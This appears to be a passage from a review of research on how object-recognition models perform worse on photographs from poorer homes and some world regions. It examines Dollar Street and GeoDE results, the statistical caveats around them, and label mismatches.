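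Neither version is a random sample of the world's homes or the objects in them. According to the datasheet published with the release, *Dollar Street Dataset NeurIPS 2022 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Submission Supplementary Materials* (2022), collection began in 2014, and Gapminder chose objects that bring out differences in living standards. Toilets and stoves show these differences better than spoons do. An accuracy gap measured on Dollar Street may therefore be larger than the gap for household objects in general.

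### Six recognition systems in 2019

DeVries and colleagues were the first to use the collection for a large test of object recognition. They tested the February 2019 versions of five commercial services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and a network trained on a public dataset from the Chinese company Tencent. They dropped abstract topics such as "most loved item" and kept 117 topics.

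The commercial services return labels that don't come from a fixed list, such as "bathroom accessory" and "foodstuff", so a program can't score them by exact match. The team showed people each photograph with its Dollar Street label and asked whether any of a system's first five labels matched. It then grouped the photographs by income, with about 2,370 in each group, and averaged the results over the six systems.

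The six systems were about 10 percentage points less accurate on photographs from homes with incomes below $50 a month than on those from homes with incomes above $3,500. They were also 15 to 20 points less accurate on photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than on those from the United States. For a photograph of soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month, all six systems gave "food" as their first guess, and Microsoft's next guesses were cheese, bread, cake and a sandwich.

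The income result is fairly strong because every system showed the same pattern, even though different companies built them. There is much less evidence for the country results. The 2022 release averages about 95 images per home, so its 52 Somali images could all come from one family. If the 2019 copy was similar, the Somali score is weak evidence about Somalia as a whole. The evidence for Burkina Faso is better, but at that average, its 528 images in the release would come from only about six homes.

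All the judges lived in the United States. Someone who has never seen a particular kind of stove might reject a correct answer, or accept a vague one because nothing better comes to mind. DeVries and colleagues looked at examples and thought the effect was very small, but they didn't measure it. They could have done so at little expense by having a second panel from other countries mark the same answers.

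### CLIP on the same homes

Gustafson and colleagues tested a small version of CLIP on Dollar Street by giving it the dataset's class names and counting an answer as correct if the right name was among its top five guesses. Accuracy was 25.7 points lower for the low-income group than for the high-income group, even though CLIP had learned from far more varied pictures than the classifiers of 2019. They also tested models with other designs and training methods, including one trained on a billion images, and most showed comparable drops.

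Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea measured how similar CLIP's vector for each photograph was to the vector for the correct topic. The average score was 0.233 in the poorest quarter of the images, 0.250 in the next, 0.257 in the third and 0.256 in the richest. Two larger encoders gave the same pattern, with almost no difference between the top two quarters. Income and score were moderately correlated (0.35), and many photographs from poor homes scored well.

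A low score for the right label doesn't always mean a wrong answer, since the wrong labels may score lower still. The team therefore also ran a search test. If the collection contained 300 photographs of toilets, the program picked the 300 images that scored highest for "toilet", and the team counted how many of the real toilets were among them. For "toilet paper", the results by income were:

| Income quartile | Photographs found |
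|---|---|
| Poorest | 7.3% |
| Lower middle | 36.7% |
| Upper middle | 69.9% |
| Richest | 86.5% |

Over all topics, the search missed 86.5% of the images from the poorest quartile. This is a serious problem for anyone searching a photo library, but the figure overstates how often CLIP would name the object wrongly. Suppose a collection has four toilets. The two in rich homes score 0.30 and 0.29, and the two in poor homes score 0.24 and 0.23. Two tiled bathrooms with no toilet in view score 0.26 and 0.25. The search returns the four highest-scoring images, so it misses both toilets in poor homes. Yet if CLIP had to name the object in each of those two images, "toilet" might still score higher than every other label.

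The country results from this search mostly followed income. Seven of the ten countries with the lowest results were African countries with low average incomes, and nine of the ten with the highest were relatively rich. Nwatu and colleagues treat the exception, Guatemala, as a low-income country where CLIP does well. But the release contains only 110 Guatemalan images, roughly what one home provides, so a single tidy, well-lit house could explain the result.

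### Better models, wider gaps

These tests each covered a few models. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) compared 98 models, from early image classifiers to large CLIP models, to find out whether progress on ImageNet carries over to homes around the world. For every 10 points models gained on ImageNet, they gained about 12 on a newer test set modelled on it, but only about 5 on Dollar Street.

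Accuracy also rose almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa. The gap between the two continents was more than three times as wide for the best models as for the weakest, partly because a model that recognises almost nothing can't have much of a gap. It is fairer to compare models that all work reasonably well. ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, had an average gap of 14.5 points, and the best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0 points. The gap therefore grew a little while accuracy on the usual tests improved a great deal.

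Newer results look much the same. Wang and colleagues' scores for each income group also show which groups benefit from a larger model. All scores below are top-1 accuracies after training on 100 billion pairs.

| Monthly income | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | 32.0% | 34.1% | 2.1 |
| $200 to $685 | 44.3% | 48.2% | 3.9 |
| $685 to $1,998 | 56.3% | 62.2% | 5.9 |
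| Over $1,998 | 61.0% | 66.1% | 5.1 |

The larger model was more accurate in every income group, but its accuracy rose by more than twice as many points for photographs from the richest homes as for those from the poorest. The same thing happened with 10 billion training pairs, but with 1 billion, both groups gained between 2 and 3 points. Even the largest model named the object correctly in only about a third of the photographs from the poorest homes.

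*STAMP* (2026) proposes a way to predict how well a model will do on unfamiliar data, and includes a test on 1,600 Dollar Street images. The models its method ranked highest did better on images from rich and poor homes by about the same proportion. Equal proportional improvements still widen the gap in percentage points, because a 10% improvement raises 60% to 66% but 30% only to 33%. The homes in this test had monthly incomes between $210 and $1,841, which leaves out nearly all of the poorest and richest quarters, where the difference is greatest.

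Models trained without captions also have a gap, so captions can't be the whole explanation. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a large model trained on images alone. The model performed 23% worse in the low-income group than in the high-income group, and about as well in the middle group as in the high one. The relative difference between Europe and Africa was a little over 14%, down from more than 17% for its predecessor, DINOv2. This drop is one of the few signs of a gap narrowing between generations of a model.

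Nobody seems to have published comparable scores by income for chat models, so it isn't clear how much they share these weaknesses. Scoring their free-text answers would bring back the problem that DeVries and colleagues solved with human judges. Testing any recent model trained on the web is also difficult because Gapminder's photographs and labels have been online for years, and some may be in the training data.

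### Why the gaps can't be read as a trend

Put side by side, the published gaps seem to show that things have become much worse since 2019.

| Study | Models | Scoring | Groups compared | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVries and colleagues | Six systems of 2019 | Top-5, human judges, 117 classes | Under $50 and over $3,500 | about 10 |
| Gaviria Rojas and colleagues | ImageNet classifiers | Top-5, 96 classes | Poorest and richest quartile | 39.4 |
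| Gustafson and colleagues | CLIP | Top-5, Dollar Street class names | Low and high of three groups | 25.7 |
| Richards and colleagues | Best CLIP model | Top-1, 96 classes | Africa and Europe | 17.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Largest SigLIP model | Top-1, 96 classes | Poorest and richest quartile | 32.1 |

These tests differ in almost every way, including how many of the model's guesses count. For example, a model's first guess (top-1) might be right for 65% of photographs from rich homes and 35% from poor ones, while its first five guesses (top-5) might include the right answer for 90% and 70%. The gap would then be 30 points by top-1 and 20 by top-5, for the same model and the same photographs. The gap could instead be wider by top-5 if the extra guesses mostly helped with photographs from rich homes.

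The list of classes also affects the results. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues matched 96 topics to ImageNet classes and excluded topics that had no equivalent or fewer than 50 pictures, which left 21,536 of the 38,479 images. A model choosing among 96 names also has fewer wrong answers available than one choosing among a thousand. The wording of the names alone can change the gap between rich and poor homes. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) described objects to CLIP by their use, and the gap shrank by a median of 6 points.

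The 2019 gap is the smallest of the income gaps, although it should have been the largest because it compares homes with the most extreme incomes. The most likely reason is lenient human marking, since a judge can accept "cookware" for a cooking pot, while an automatic test requires the exact class.

One comparison across studies is fairly reliable. The ImageNet classifiers had the correct label among their top five predictions for 18.0% of photographs from the poorest quartile. Wang's largest model was correct with its top prediction for 34.1%, on the same 96 topics and nearly the same income brackets. Top-five accuracy is the easier measure, so recognition in poor homes has improved by at least 16 percentage points, unless the newer model had a much easier list of labels to choose from. The gap between rich and poor homes can be compared safely only within a study, and within studies it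 has mostly stayed the same or grown.

### Income or geography

Richards and colleagues measured a gap between Europe and Africa, and Wang's team measured one between rich and poor homes. These may largely be the same gap. Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of photographs from rich homes and 50% from poor ones in every region. If 80% of the photographs from one region come from rich homes, but only 20% do in another, the model will score 74% in the first region and 56% in the second. That is a gap of 18 points, even though geography has no effect of its own.

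DeVries and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating their test on the 2,221 photographs from India, the country with the most photographs. Accuracy still rose with income, so income, or something that goes with it, matters independently of country. But India's poorer homes may be in different states from its richer ones, or more often in villages.

The team concluded that income and location both affect object recognition, but the Indian test supports only the effect of income. Showing an effect of location would require comparing homes with the same income in different countries, and Dollar Street is too small for that. Its 404 homes average about six per country, or fewer than two per country in each of four income groups. Having 95 photographs from a home doesn't help much, because they share the same light, photographer and family's taste.

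Comparing whole continents within an income group is more realistic. If the homes were evenly spread, each combination of continent and income quartile would have about 25, but they are not. Gustafson and colleagues attribute part of the similarity between regional and income differences in their data to the overlap between region and income. The comparison would be weakest for rich African homes and poor European ones, where it is most needed.

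According to Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, Dollar Street's creators believe that homes differ in appearance mainly by income and less by country. The recognition results fit that view. But Gapminder chose the objects to show differences in living standards, so the collection is better suited to finding an effect of income than of place. A test using breads or festival clothes might well show a larger effect of place.

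Richards and colleagues found that the CLIP model with a 17.0-point gap between continents on Dollar Street had a gap of only 6.5 points on GeoDE, whose photographs were commissioned to compare regions. If geography alone caused most of the Dollar Street gap, we would expect a larger gap on GeoDE. However, the two sets also contain different objects and different kinds of households, so the 10-point difference can't be attributed to income alone.

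## Commissioned photographs balanced by region: GeoDE

Dollar Street is poorly suited to comparing regions, so Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) designed GeoDE as a better test. They paid people in six regions of the world to photograph 40 kinds of object. The dataset contains 61,940 photographs, an average of about 258 for each combination of object and region.

### Choosing the objects and regions

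The team wanted objects that look different from place to place. But to find out which objects do, it needed the kind of dataset it was trying to build. It therefore started from the tags in Dollar Street and GeoYFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs that other researchers had selected to cover many countries. After dropping GeoYFCC's rarest tags, the team ran three checks on the remaining 745:

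- It trained a classifier to detect a tag without using any photographs from one region, then tested it on that region. If the classifier did much worse there than elsewhere, the object probably looks unusual in that region. This picked out 277 tags.
- It trained a classifier to guess the region from photographs with a given tag. The classifier was right more than half the time for 223 tags.
- It grouped each tag's photographs by appearance and looked at how each region's photographs spread across the groups. This picked out 75 tags, many of which the other checks had also found.

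The researchers then went through the results by hand and removed tags that don't name an object, such as "arctic", and tags for wild animals such as camels, which don't live in every region. They also merged related tags, so that temples, churches, mosques and stupas all became "religious building". The final list ranges from toothbrushes and light switches to buses and monuments.

Favouring objects that vary in appearance should make the accuracy gap larger than it would be for a random list of household goods, but keeping only objects found in every region should make it smaller. A model is most likely to fail on objects that rarely appear in its training data.

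Public datasets had few images from most of the six regions. Within each region, the team concentrated on three or four countries where Appen, the company that recruited the workers, already had people, but workers elsewhere in the region could also take part. *GeoDiv* (2026), which measures how varied a set of images is, includes GeoDE's image counts by country for ten of the 40 classes. Dividing these by GeoDE's own regional counts gives the approximate shares in the last column.

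| Region | Main countries | Largest contributor in the ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa | Nigeria, 50% |
| Americas | Argentina, Colombia, Mexico | Colombia, 39% |
| East Asia | China, Japan, South Korea | Japan, 68% |
| Europe | Italy, Romania, Spain, United Kingdom | Italy, 36% |
| South-East Asia | Indonesia, Philippines, Thailand | Indonesia, 50% |
| West Asia | Saudi Arabia, Turkey, United Arab Emirates | Turkey, 75% |

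A score for "West Asia" is therefore mostly a score for Turkey. The ten classes contain no images from India or the United States. The United States supplies more of the training images than any other country, and models may do better there than in Europe. If so, GeoDE understates the gap between the places where models do best and worst.

### How the workers took the photographs

More than 4,500 people took part. Each could submit up to three photographs per kind of object, but each photograph had to show a different object, not the same bag from three angles, for example. Participants had to take new photographs with Appen's phone app, with the location function switched on. The object had to be well lit, in the foreground and unobstructed, and fill at least a quarter of the picture. Participants could not submit blurred or filtered photographs, and were asked to avoid people and licence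 plates. Appen's staff checked every photograph by hand.

The wording of a request could change what people sent. At first the team received too few photographs of stoves, so it clarified that a stove was "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction". That brought in more photographs, but the definition mentions neither charcoal nor wood, so someone who cooks on a clay jiko might reasonably conclude that it didn't count. Results in *GeoDiv* suggest that few wood or charcoal stoves were included. *GeoDiv* used a Google chat model to check whether the type of cooktop was identifiable in each picture. Wood and charcoal stoves tended to fail this check, but only 0.92% of GeoDE's stoves did.

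The photographs cost US$1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time. At that price, a training set the size of DataComp-1B would cost about $1.5 billion, so commissioning is practical for a test but not for training a large model from scratch. Commissioning did make the legal terms clear, because the workers explicitly agreed to let others use their photographs for machine learning and the team owns the copyright. Information that could identify someone appeared in 0.78% of the photographs. The team reports that the published dataset contains none, though some pictures show unrecognisable people in the background.

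### Commissioned and uploaded photographs

People usually upload photographs they think others will want to see, which rarely include pictures of their dustbins. Ramaswamy and colleagues expected that asking people for photographs of particular objects would avoid this selection. In their examples, the stoves in GeoDE look more used than those in ImageNet, and more of them have only one or two burners.

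To measure the difference, the GeoDE team converted photographs from GeoDE and GeoYFCC into vectors and trained a simple classifier to tell which collection each one came from. It was right 96.3% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the classifier could have relied on differences in the objects and regions the collections cover. The collections' unequal sizes could also have raised its accuracy. GeoYFCC has at least 330,000 images, so if the team used both collections in full, always answering "GeoYFCC" would have been right at least 84% of the time.

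The classifier also distinguished GeoDE from Dollar Street with 96.1% accuracy. Gapminder's photographers took Dollar Street's pictures specially for the collection, so high accuracy can't show that uploading makes photographs different. The team got better evidence by plotting the vectors for one object in one region at a time, which kept the object and region the same across datasets. GeoDE's photographs overlapped much more with Dollar Street's than with GeoYFCC's, though the plots don't measure the difference.

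Photographs from one collection can be poor substitutes for those from another, even when they show the same kinds of object. The team took 13 kinds found in both GeoDE and Dollar Street and trained simple classifiers on each collection. When tested on Dollar Street, a classifier needed 3,000 GeoDE training photographs to match one trained on 250 from Dollar Street. When tested on GeoDE, a classifier trained on all 4,788 available Dollar Street photographs did worse than one trained on 250 from GeoDE. A classifier that scores well on one collection therefore may not score well on the other.

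GeoYFCC also has weaknesses as a test of recognition. It covers 62 countries, but most are in Europe. The 20 most common of its 1,197 tags account for 34% of the dataset. The tags, which serve as labels, are also noisy, so a model may be marked wrong for failing to recognize a footstool in a photograph that is tagged "footstool" but doesn't contain one.

### What CLIP got wrong in 2023

Ramaswamy's team tested a small version of CLIP by giving it the 40 class names. For comparison, the team trained a classifier on ImageNet photographs of 38 of the classes.

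| Region | ImageNet classifier | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 62.7% | 78.7% |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 79.9% |
| South-East Asia | 67.3% | 81.9% |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 84.0% |
| Americas | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| Europe | 69.9% | 85.8% |

Both models did best on photographs from Europe and worst on those from Africa, with a gap of just over 7 points. Both also did worse in East Asia than in the Americas. National wealth can't explain that result, because Japan appears to supply most of East Asia's photographs and is much richer than Argentina, Colombia or Mexico. This is evidence that place matters independently of wealth, which the Dollar Street results left open. It isn't conclusive, because GeoDE doesn't record household income, and Japanese workers for Appen may not have typical Japanese homes.

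Some classes had much larger gaps. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but only 67% in East Asia. It recognised more than 88% of fences in Europe, compared with 60% in Africa and 59% in South-East Asia. The East Asian stove result again mostly reflects Japan, since the country counts list 161 stoves from Japan, 25 from South Korea and 15 from China.

Other classes were difficult everywhere. CLIP's accuracy over all regions was 37.3% for dustbins, 54.1% for medicine, 59.0% for cleaning equipment and 63.2% for spices. The probabilities it gave to the correct name varied widely for spices in every region, but for stoves only in Africa, East Asia and South-East Asia. They were much lower for religious buildings in East Asia, where GeoDE includes many temples and monasteries. CLIP also tended to label houses in Asia as religious buildings. A low score for a class is therefore not always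 a sign of geographic bias, and spices may just be hard to identify from a row of jars and packets.

### Could the regional differences be chance?

With a few hundred photographs per object and region, some regions will score higher than others by luck. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this for each object:

1. They calculated CLIP's accuracy for the object over all regions together.
2. They divided the object's photographs into six random groups, ignoring where the photographs came from, and calculated the accuracy in each group.
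3. They repeated this 500 times and worked out the range that contained 95% of the results.
4. They checked whether the real accuracy in the best or worst region fell outside that range.

If an object has 258 photographs from each region and CLIP names 80% of them all correctly, most random groups of 258 would score between about 75.5% and 84.5%. Chance could easily explain differences among regions that scored between 77% and 83%, but a score of 70% for one region would be much harder to explain that way.

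For 31 of the 40 objects, at least one region fell outside the range. Some of these results may be due to chance. Each of the six regions has about a 5% chance of falling outside the range by luck, so ten or eleven objects would be expected to have at least one such region even if region made no difference. The observed number is about three times as high.

The team then applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard for running many tests at once. It divides the accepted 5% risk of a false result by the number of tests, here 40, which gives about 0.1%, so the range must contain 99.9% of the random results. For 21 objects, at least one region still fell outside this range, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one such object on average.

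The broad conclusion is secure, but the exact count of 21 is less certain. Five hundred repetitions are too few to locate the ends of a 99.9% range precisely, because only a handful of extreme results determine them. The method also treats every photograph as independent, although one worker could send three pictures of the same kind of object, perhaps from the same kitchen. In the worst case, 258 photographs would give only as much information as 86 independent ones, and the 95% range in the example would widen to about 72% to 88%. Some of the 21 objects might then drop out of the count. The gap of nearly 30 points for fences is too large to disappear this way.

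The test also doesn't show whether the objects themselves cause the differences. Phones, lighting and backgrounds may also vary by region, and the shuffling doesn't separate their effects from those of the objects.

### What a nearly solved test still measures

Newer models make far fewer errors on GeoDE. In February 2025, Wang and colleagues reported error rates of about 5% for the two larger of their SigLIP models trained on 100 billion pairs, and about 9% for the smallest. The largest model's accuracy was 93.6% for Africa, 96.3% for Europe and between 95.1% and 95.8% for the other four regions. The SigLIP 2 models that Tschannen and colleagues released the same month had overall accuracies between 90.6% and 95.7%.

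The gap between Africa and Europe shrank from 7.1 points for CLIP to 2.7 points for the largest SigLIP model. But a gap in percentage points has to shrink as every region approaches 100%, so error rates give a fuller picture:

| Model | Errors, Africa | Errors, Europe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2023 test) | 21.3% | 14.2% | 1.5 |
| Largest SigLIP model (2025 test) | 6.4% | 3.7% | 1.7 |

Errors fell more in absolute terms for African photographs, by nearly 15 per hundred compared with about 10 for Europe. Yet the newer model is still more likely to fail on a photograph from Africa than on one from Europe, and the ratio of the two error rates is slightly higher than before. The two teams may have worded the labels differently, so this small rise is weak evidence that the relative gap has grown. East Asia has clearly improved relative to Europe, from about 6 points behind to 1 point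 behind.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. GeoDE has separate classes for "dustbin" and "waste container", and many people would use either name for the same bin. The two classes contain 3,007 photographs, nearly 5% of the dataset. A model that made no other mistakes but chose between these two labels at random would mislabel about half of these photographs, giving an overall error rate of 2.4%, half that of the best SigLIP models. "Stall" and "storefront" may overlap similarly, as may "light fixture" and "streetlight/lantern".

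Overlapping labels can create a gap between regions, because the number of photographs per class is only roughly balanced. Dustbins make up 3.5% of the African photographs and 2.6% of the European ones. If a model recognised bins equally well in both regions but called every one a waste container, it would lose 0.8 points more in Africa than in Europe, nearly a third of the present gap. Nobody has published the newer models' errors by both class and region, so it isn't clear whether this happens. Merging the two classes and recalculating the scores would be an easy check.

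Strong models now score so close to the maximum on GeoDE that it is a poor way to rank them on naming everyday objects. It can still show that a model does badly in one region. Researchers also use its photographs to test geo-localisation. Using the model's image vectors, a simple classifier learns from ten photographs per place and then predicts where other photographs came from. The largest SigLIP 2 model in Tschannen's tests scored 95.7% for naming the object but only 52.0% for predicting the country.

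Models that name objects about equally well can also differ more clearly in geo-localisation. From SigLIP to a SigLIP 2 model of the same medium size, object-naming accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.9%, while region-prediction accuracy rose from 36.2% to 44.4%. But Tschannen and colleagues saw little or no benefit when they broke down the object scores by region. A model can evidently learn more about what places look like without becoming noticeably fairer at naming objects. It may have learned more about floor tiles, wall sockets or daylight than about the objects themselves.

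### People and places outside the test

Wang's largest model scored 95% on GeoDE but 52.6% on Dollar Street, so a GeoDE score is not a reliable estimate of how many of the things in people's homes a model will recognise. Some of the difference comes from Dollar Street's longer and less literal list of labels. But the GeoDE photographs are also easier by design, because the instructions to workers rule out pictures such as one of a stove in a dark kitchen, half hidden by a pot.

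The instructions also allow unplanned patterns in how objects are photographed. According to *GeoDiv*, GeoDE's photographs of cars tend to show them from the side. Side views make the cars easier to compare across regions, but they don't test how well a model recognises cars from behind.

The choice of workers may matter even more. Each worker needed a smartphone, an internet connection and an account with a company that offers paid online tasks. Many of the poorest households, which have the highest error rates on Dollar Street, can't meet those conditions, so GeoDE probably compares the regions' better-off people more than their whole populations. Extreme poverty is therefore less likely to explain the regional gaps, but the gaps may be larger among poorer people.

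Other collections cover some of the missing places. OpenImages Extended has 478,000 photographs that volunteers took with a game-like app, more than 80% of them from India. Its labels come from software, with descriptions written by people, so they are less dependable than GeoDE's. GeoNet covers only North America and Asia, so it is suitable for comparing those two but not for testing recognition in Africa or South America. Combining scores from these collections wouldn't produce a balanced world test. If a model did worse on Indian photographs from OpenImages Extended than on Nigerian ones from GeoDE, the cause could be the place, the labels or the way people took the pictures.

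## Why the errors occur: how objects look and how they are labelled

When a model fails to find a refrigerator in a photograph from a poor home, the refrigerator may look unlike those in the training data, or the picture may not contain one. DeVries and colleagues raised both possibilities in 2019. They thought most errors came from unusual-looking objects and unusual settings, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. But they also noticed that some objects labelled "refrigerator" in Dollar Street were pots and pans that families used to keep things cool.

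More varied training photographs could help with unusual-looking refrigerators, but not with a cooking pot that the test calls a refrigerator.

### Sixteen ways a photograph can be unusual

The most detailed study of appearance is by Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, in *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, the published version of the preprint that measured CLIP's income gap. The team took about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs whose topics match ImageNet classes and chose three typical pictures for each class. Annotators in Indonesia then marked how each photograph differed from the typical ones. They chose from 16 factors that Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, had introduced for studying errors on ImageNet:

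- the object itself: colour, pattern, texture, shape, or a different subcategory of the same thing
- its position and size: pose, larger, smaller, or only partly in view
- its surroundings: background, several objects, another object in the way, or a person in the way
- the picture as a whole: brighter, darker, or a different style

The annotators could mark several factors and chose 3.2 per photograph on average. Pose, background and pattern were the most common at every income level, and most factors were about as common in poor homes as in rich ones. The clear exception was texture. For example, a rough clay stove might be marked for texture if the typical stoves were smooth enamel. Annotators marked texture in 10.2% of low-income photographs, 4.2% of middle-income ones and 2.0% of high-income ones. They marked it in 7.8% of photographs from Africa and 2% of those from Europe.

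The choice of typical pictures affects these results. The team used the pictures that a ResNet-50 classifier had labelled correctly with the most confidence, and chose by hand only where the classifier had labelled none correctly. The annotators therefore recorded how far each photograph differed from the ones easiest for a standard classifier. One would expect this alone to produce some link between the marks and recognition errors.

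### Texture, darkness and occlusion

To find out which factors go with errors, Gustafson and colleagues calculated an error ratio for each:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{P(\text{factor} \mid \text{error}) - P(\text{factor})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

Suppose annotators mark texture in 50 of 1,000 photographs, or 5%. A model gets 200 of the photographs wrong, and 20 of these, or 10%, are marked for texture. The error ratio is (10 − 5) / 5 = 1, so texture is twice as common among the errors as among all the photographs. A ratio of 0 would mean texture was equally common in both, and a negative ratio would mean it was rarer among the errors.

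The table gives some of the highest ratios for a small version of CLIP. Occlusion means that another object partly hides the one in question.

| Photographs | Factors most associated with errors |
|---|---|
| All | texture 0.88, occlusion 0.76, smaller object 0.73 |
| Low income | texture 1.7, occlusion 1.2, darker 0.9 |
| High income | smaller object 2.8 |
| Africa | texture 1.6, occlusion 0.9, darker 0.8 |
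| Europe | smaller object 2.8, several objects 0.7 |

The figure of 1.7 for texture in low-income homes probably overstates the importance of texture. The published ratios are most consistent if the team compared errors in low-income homes with photographs from all homes. Based on the collection's income mix, about 4.8% of all photographs are marked for texture, compared with 10.2% of low-income ones. If CLIP did equally well on low-income photographs with and without the mark, 10.2% of its errors there would have it, and the ratio would already be 1.1. Only the excess over 1.1 is evidence that texture makes a photograph harder to recognise.

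We can estimate how much texture adds to the income gap using a hypothetical set of 1,000 low-income photographs. About 102 would be marked for texture. CLIP would get 331 of the 1,000 wrong, since its top-5 accuracy for this group was 66.9%. The last column shows how much accuracy would rise if CLIP did as well on the marked photographs as on the others.

| Assumption | Errors, texture marked | Errors, other photographs | Possible gain |
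|---|---|---|---|
| The ratio compares low-income errors with all photographs | 42% | 32% | about 1 point |
| The ratio compares them with low-income photographs only | 89% | 27% | about 6 points |
| CLIP fails on every photograph with the mark | 100% | 26% | about 8 points |

The first row fits the other results much better. If the second row were right, the ratio for texture over all incomes would be at least 1.7, but the published value is 0.88. Even in the last row's extreme case, CLIP would get about a quarter of the other low-income photographs wrong, compared with 7.4% of the high-income ones. Texture therefore can't account for most of the 25.7-point gap. Darkness and occlusion may widen the gap, but the three effects can't be added together because one photograph can have all three marks.

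Ratios for single classes are less reliable. Texture had a ratio of 7.2 for sofas in Africa, but it wasn't among the top three factors for sofas in low-income homes, where the highest ratio was 0.5, for pattern. More than half of the African photographs come from low-income homes, so we would expect these results to be more alike. The ratios are probably based on very few photographs.

### Association and cause

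In their preprint, Gustafson and colleagues wrote that the factor labels can explain the accuracy gaps. In the published version, they added that this kind of analysis is "inherently not causal". For example, a kitchen with rough walls may also be dim and crowded, and annotators could mark its texture when the poor light caused the error.

The team checked image resolution, measured in dots per inch, as one of two other possible causes. Its correlation with accuracy was weaker than 0.05 for all six models. But dots per inch is mainly a print setting stored with the image, and a dark or blurred photo can have a high value. Low image quality remains a possible cause, since darkness was one of the factors most associated with errors on photos from poor homes.

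The other check tested whether models were more accurate on classes with more training pictures. For five models trained or fine-tuned on a large version of ImageNet, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.22, so a general shortage of pictures in some classes explains little of the difference in accuracy. The check doesn't show whether a class includes the right variety of pictures, since a thousand training pictures of stoves may include no clay ones. It also left out CLIP, whose training data are private.

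The strongest evidence that appearance contributes to the errors comes from comparing classes. For each class, the team measured how much the mix of factors differed between income groups. Accuracy dropped about three times as much for the quarter of classes that differed most as for the quarter that differed least. This result doesn't depend on any single factor, such as texture. Roofs, ceilings, nappies and radios differed most between rich and poor homes, while vegetable plots differed least.

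However, mismatched labels could produce the same pattern. If a photograph tagged "toothbrush" shows a finger, an annotator comparing it with three plastic toothbrushes could reasonably mark its shape, colour and texture as different. The study would then record a difference in appearance, although the photograph shows an ordinary finger with a mismatched label.

### A model that relies less on texture

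Changing how a model is trained can give better evidence of a cause than correlations can. Gustafson and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained to rely less on texture. Both learned from the same million or so ImageNet pictures.

| Top-5 accuracy | Standard model | Less reliance on texture |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Texture marked, low income | 25.2% | 29.3% |
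| Texture marked, Africa | 18.6% | 21.6% |
| Texture marked, Asia | 24.4% | 25.0% |

The 4.1-point gain for low-income photographs is consistent with texture causing some of the errors. But no more than about 390 low-income photographs had the texture mark, so the gain comes to 16 photographs at most. That would raise accuracy across all low-income photographs by about 0.4 points. The team didn't report the change for high-income photographs, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the income gap narrowed.

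A related study by Richards and colleagues, which shares three researchers with this one, found that reducing reliance on texture did not consistently narrow regional gaps. The gap widened from 15.2 to 16.2 points on Dollar Street and narrowed from 5.0 to 4.7 on GeoDE. AugMix, which trains a model on distorted versions of its pictures, narrowed the gaps by 0.9 and 1.9 points respectively. Neither method came close to removing the difference between regions.

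### Labels that describe a use

Dollar Street's tags record an object's "household function", the term used on Gapminder's *Dollar Street* page, and this can produce odd labels. Anna Rosling Rönnlund, who created the collection, told TED about a woman in Malawi who held up a finger when asked what she used to brush her teeth. For toothpaste, she pointed to the mud walls of her hut. A family in Burkina Faso showed a twig with a sharpened end.

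The datasheet for the research release, *Dollar Street Dataset* (2022), describes the tags differently, as a list of "all possible objects shown in each image". Most recognition tests also treat the tags as object names, so for the image of the finger, "hand" is scored as wrong and "toothbrush" as right.

Nwatu and colleagues tried to separate the two meanings in *Culture Affordance Atlas*. An affordance is something that an object lets a person do. A bed, a straw mat and a Nepali charpai (a woven bed) can all afford sleeping, and a clay pot can keep food cool as a refrigerator does. The team dropped 21 subjective topics and worked through the remaining 270 as follows:

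1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, writes a short description of what each topic is for. A bed, for example, is an object that provides a place to sleep.
2. The chat model LLaVA describes what each photograph shows.
3. GPT-4 reads both descriptions and names the object that fits them, such as "straw mat".
4. GPT-4o compares that name with the original topic and decides whether they match.

On average, 38.25% of the photographs in a topic had an object name that didn't match the topic. The team also published a catalogue of 367 pairs of objects and functions, each with at least one source, mostly from ethnography. These sources are good evidence that people somewhere use an object for a given function, such as charcoal for cleaning teeth, but they don't show whether the label on a particular photograph is right.

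### How reliable is the mismatch rate?

The 38.25% figure depends on three language or vision-language models used in sequence, any of which could make a mistake. LLaVA is the biggest concern because its well-known 1.5 version uses a CLIP image encoder, so it may misidentify the same objects that CLIP does. If it described a clay stove as a flowerpot, the later steps could record a mismatch even though "stove" was correct. Such mistakes would probably be most common in images of poor homes, where CLIP performs worst. LLaVA could also hide a real mismatch, for example by calling a straw mat a bed.

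What GPT-4o counts as a match also matters. In one published example, a photograph from Togo had the topic "stove/hob", and the program named the object as charcoal. The charcoal provides the heat, but if it was burning in a stove, the original label was correct.

The team corrected some of these problems by rewriting 1,458 object names by hand, equal to about 4% of the number of photographs in the full collection. It also asked 21 people, three in each of seven countries, whether the descriptions of function fitted a sample of photographs, and they said yes 90% of the time. But it asked them only about the functions, not whether "straw mat" was the right name for the object or "bed" was the wrong one.

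Gustafson's annotators could also reject a photograph's label, which allows a rough comparison. They rejected the labels of 2,476 photographs, or 18.1% of those they saw. A second group rejected the labels of these photographs a little less than half the time. This suggests an overall rejection rate of about 9%, assuming the second group would have accepted every label that the first group accepted.

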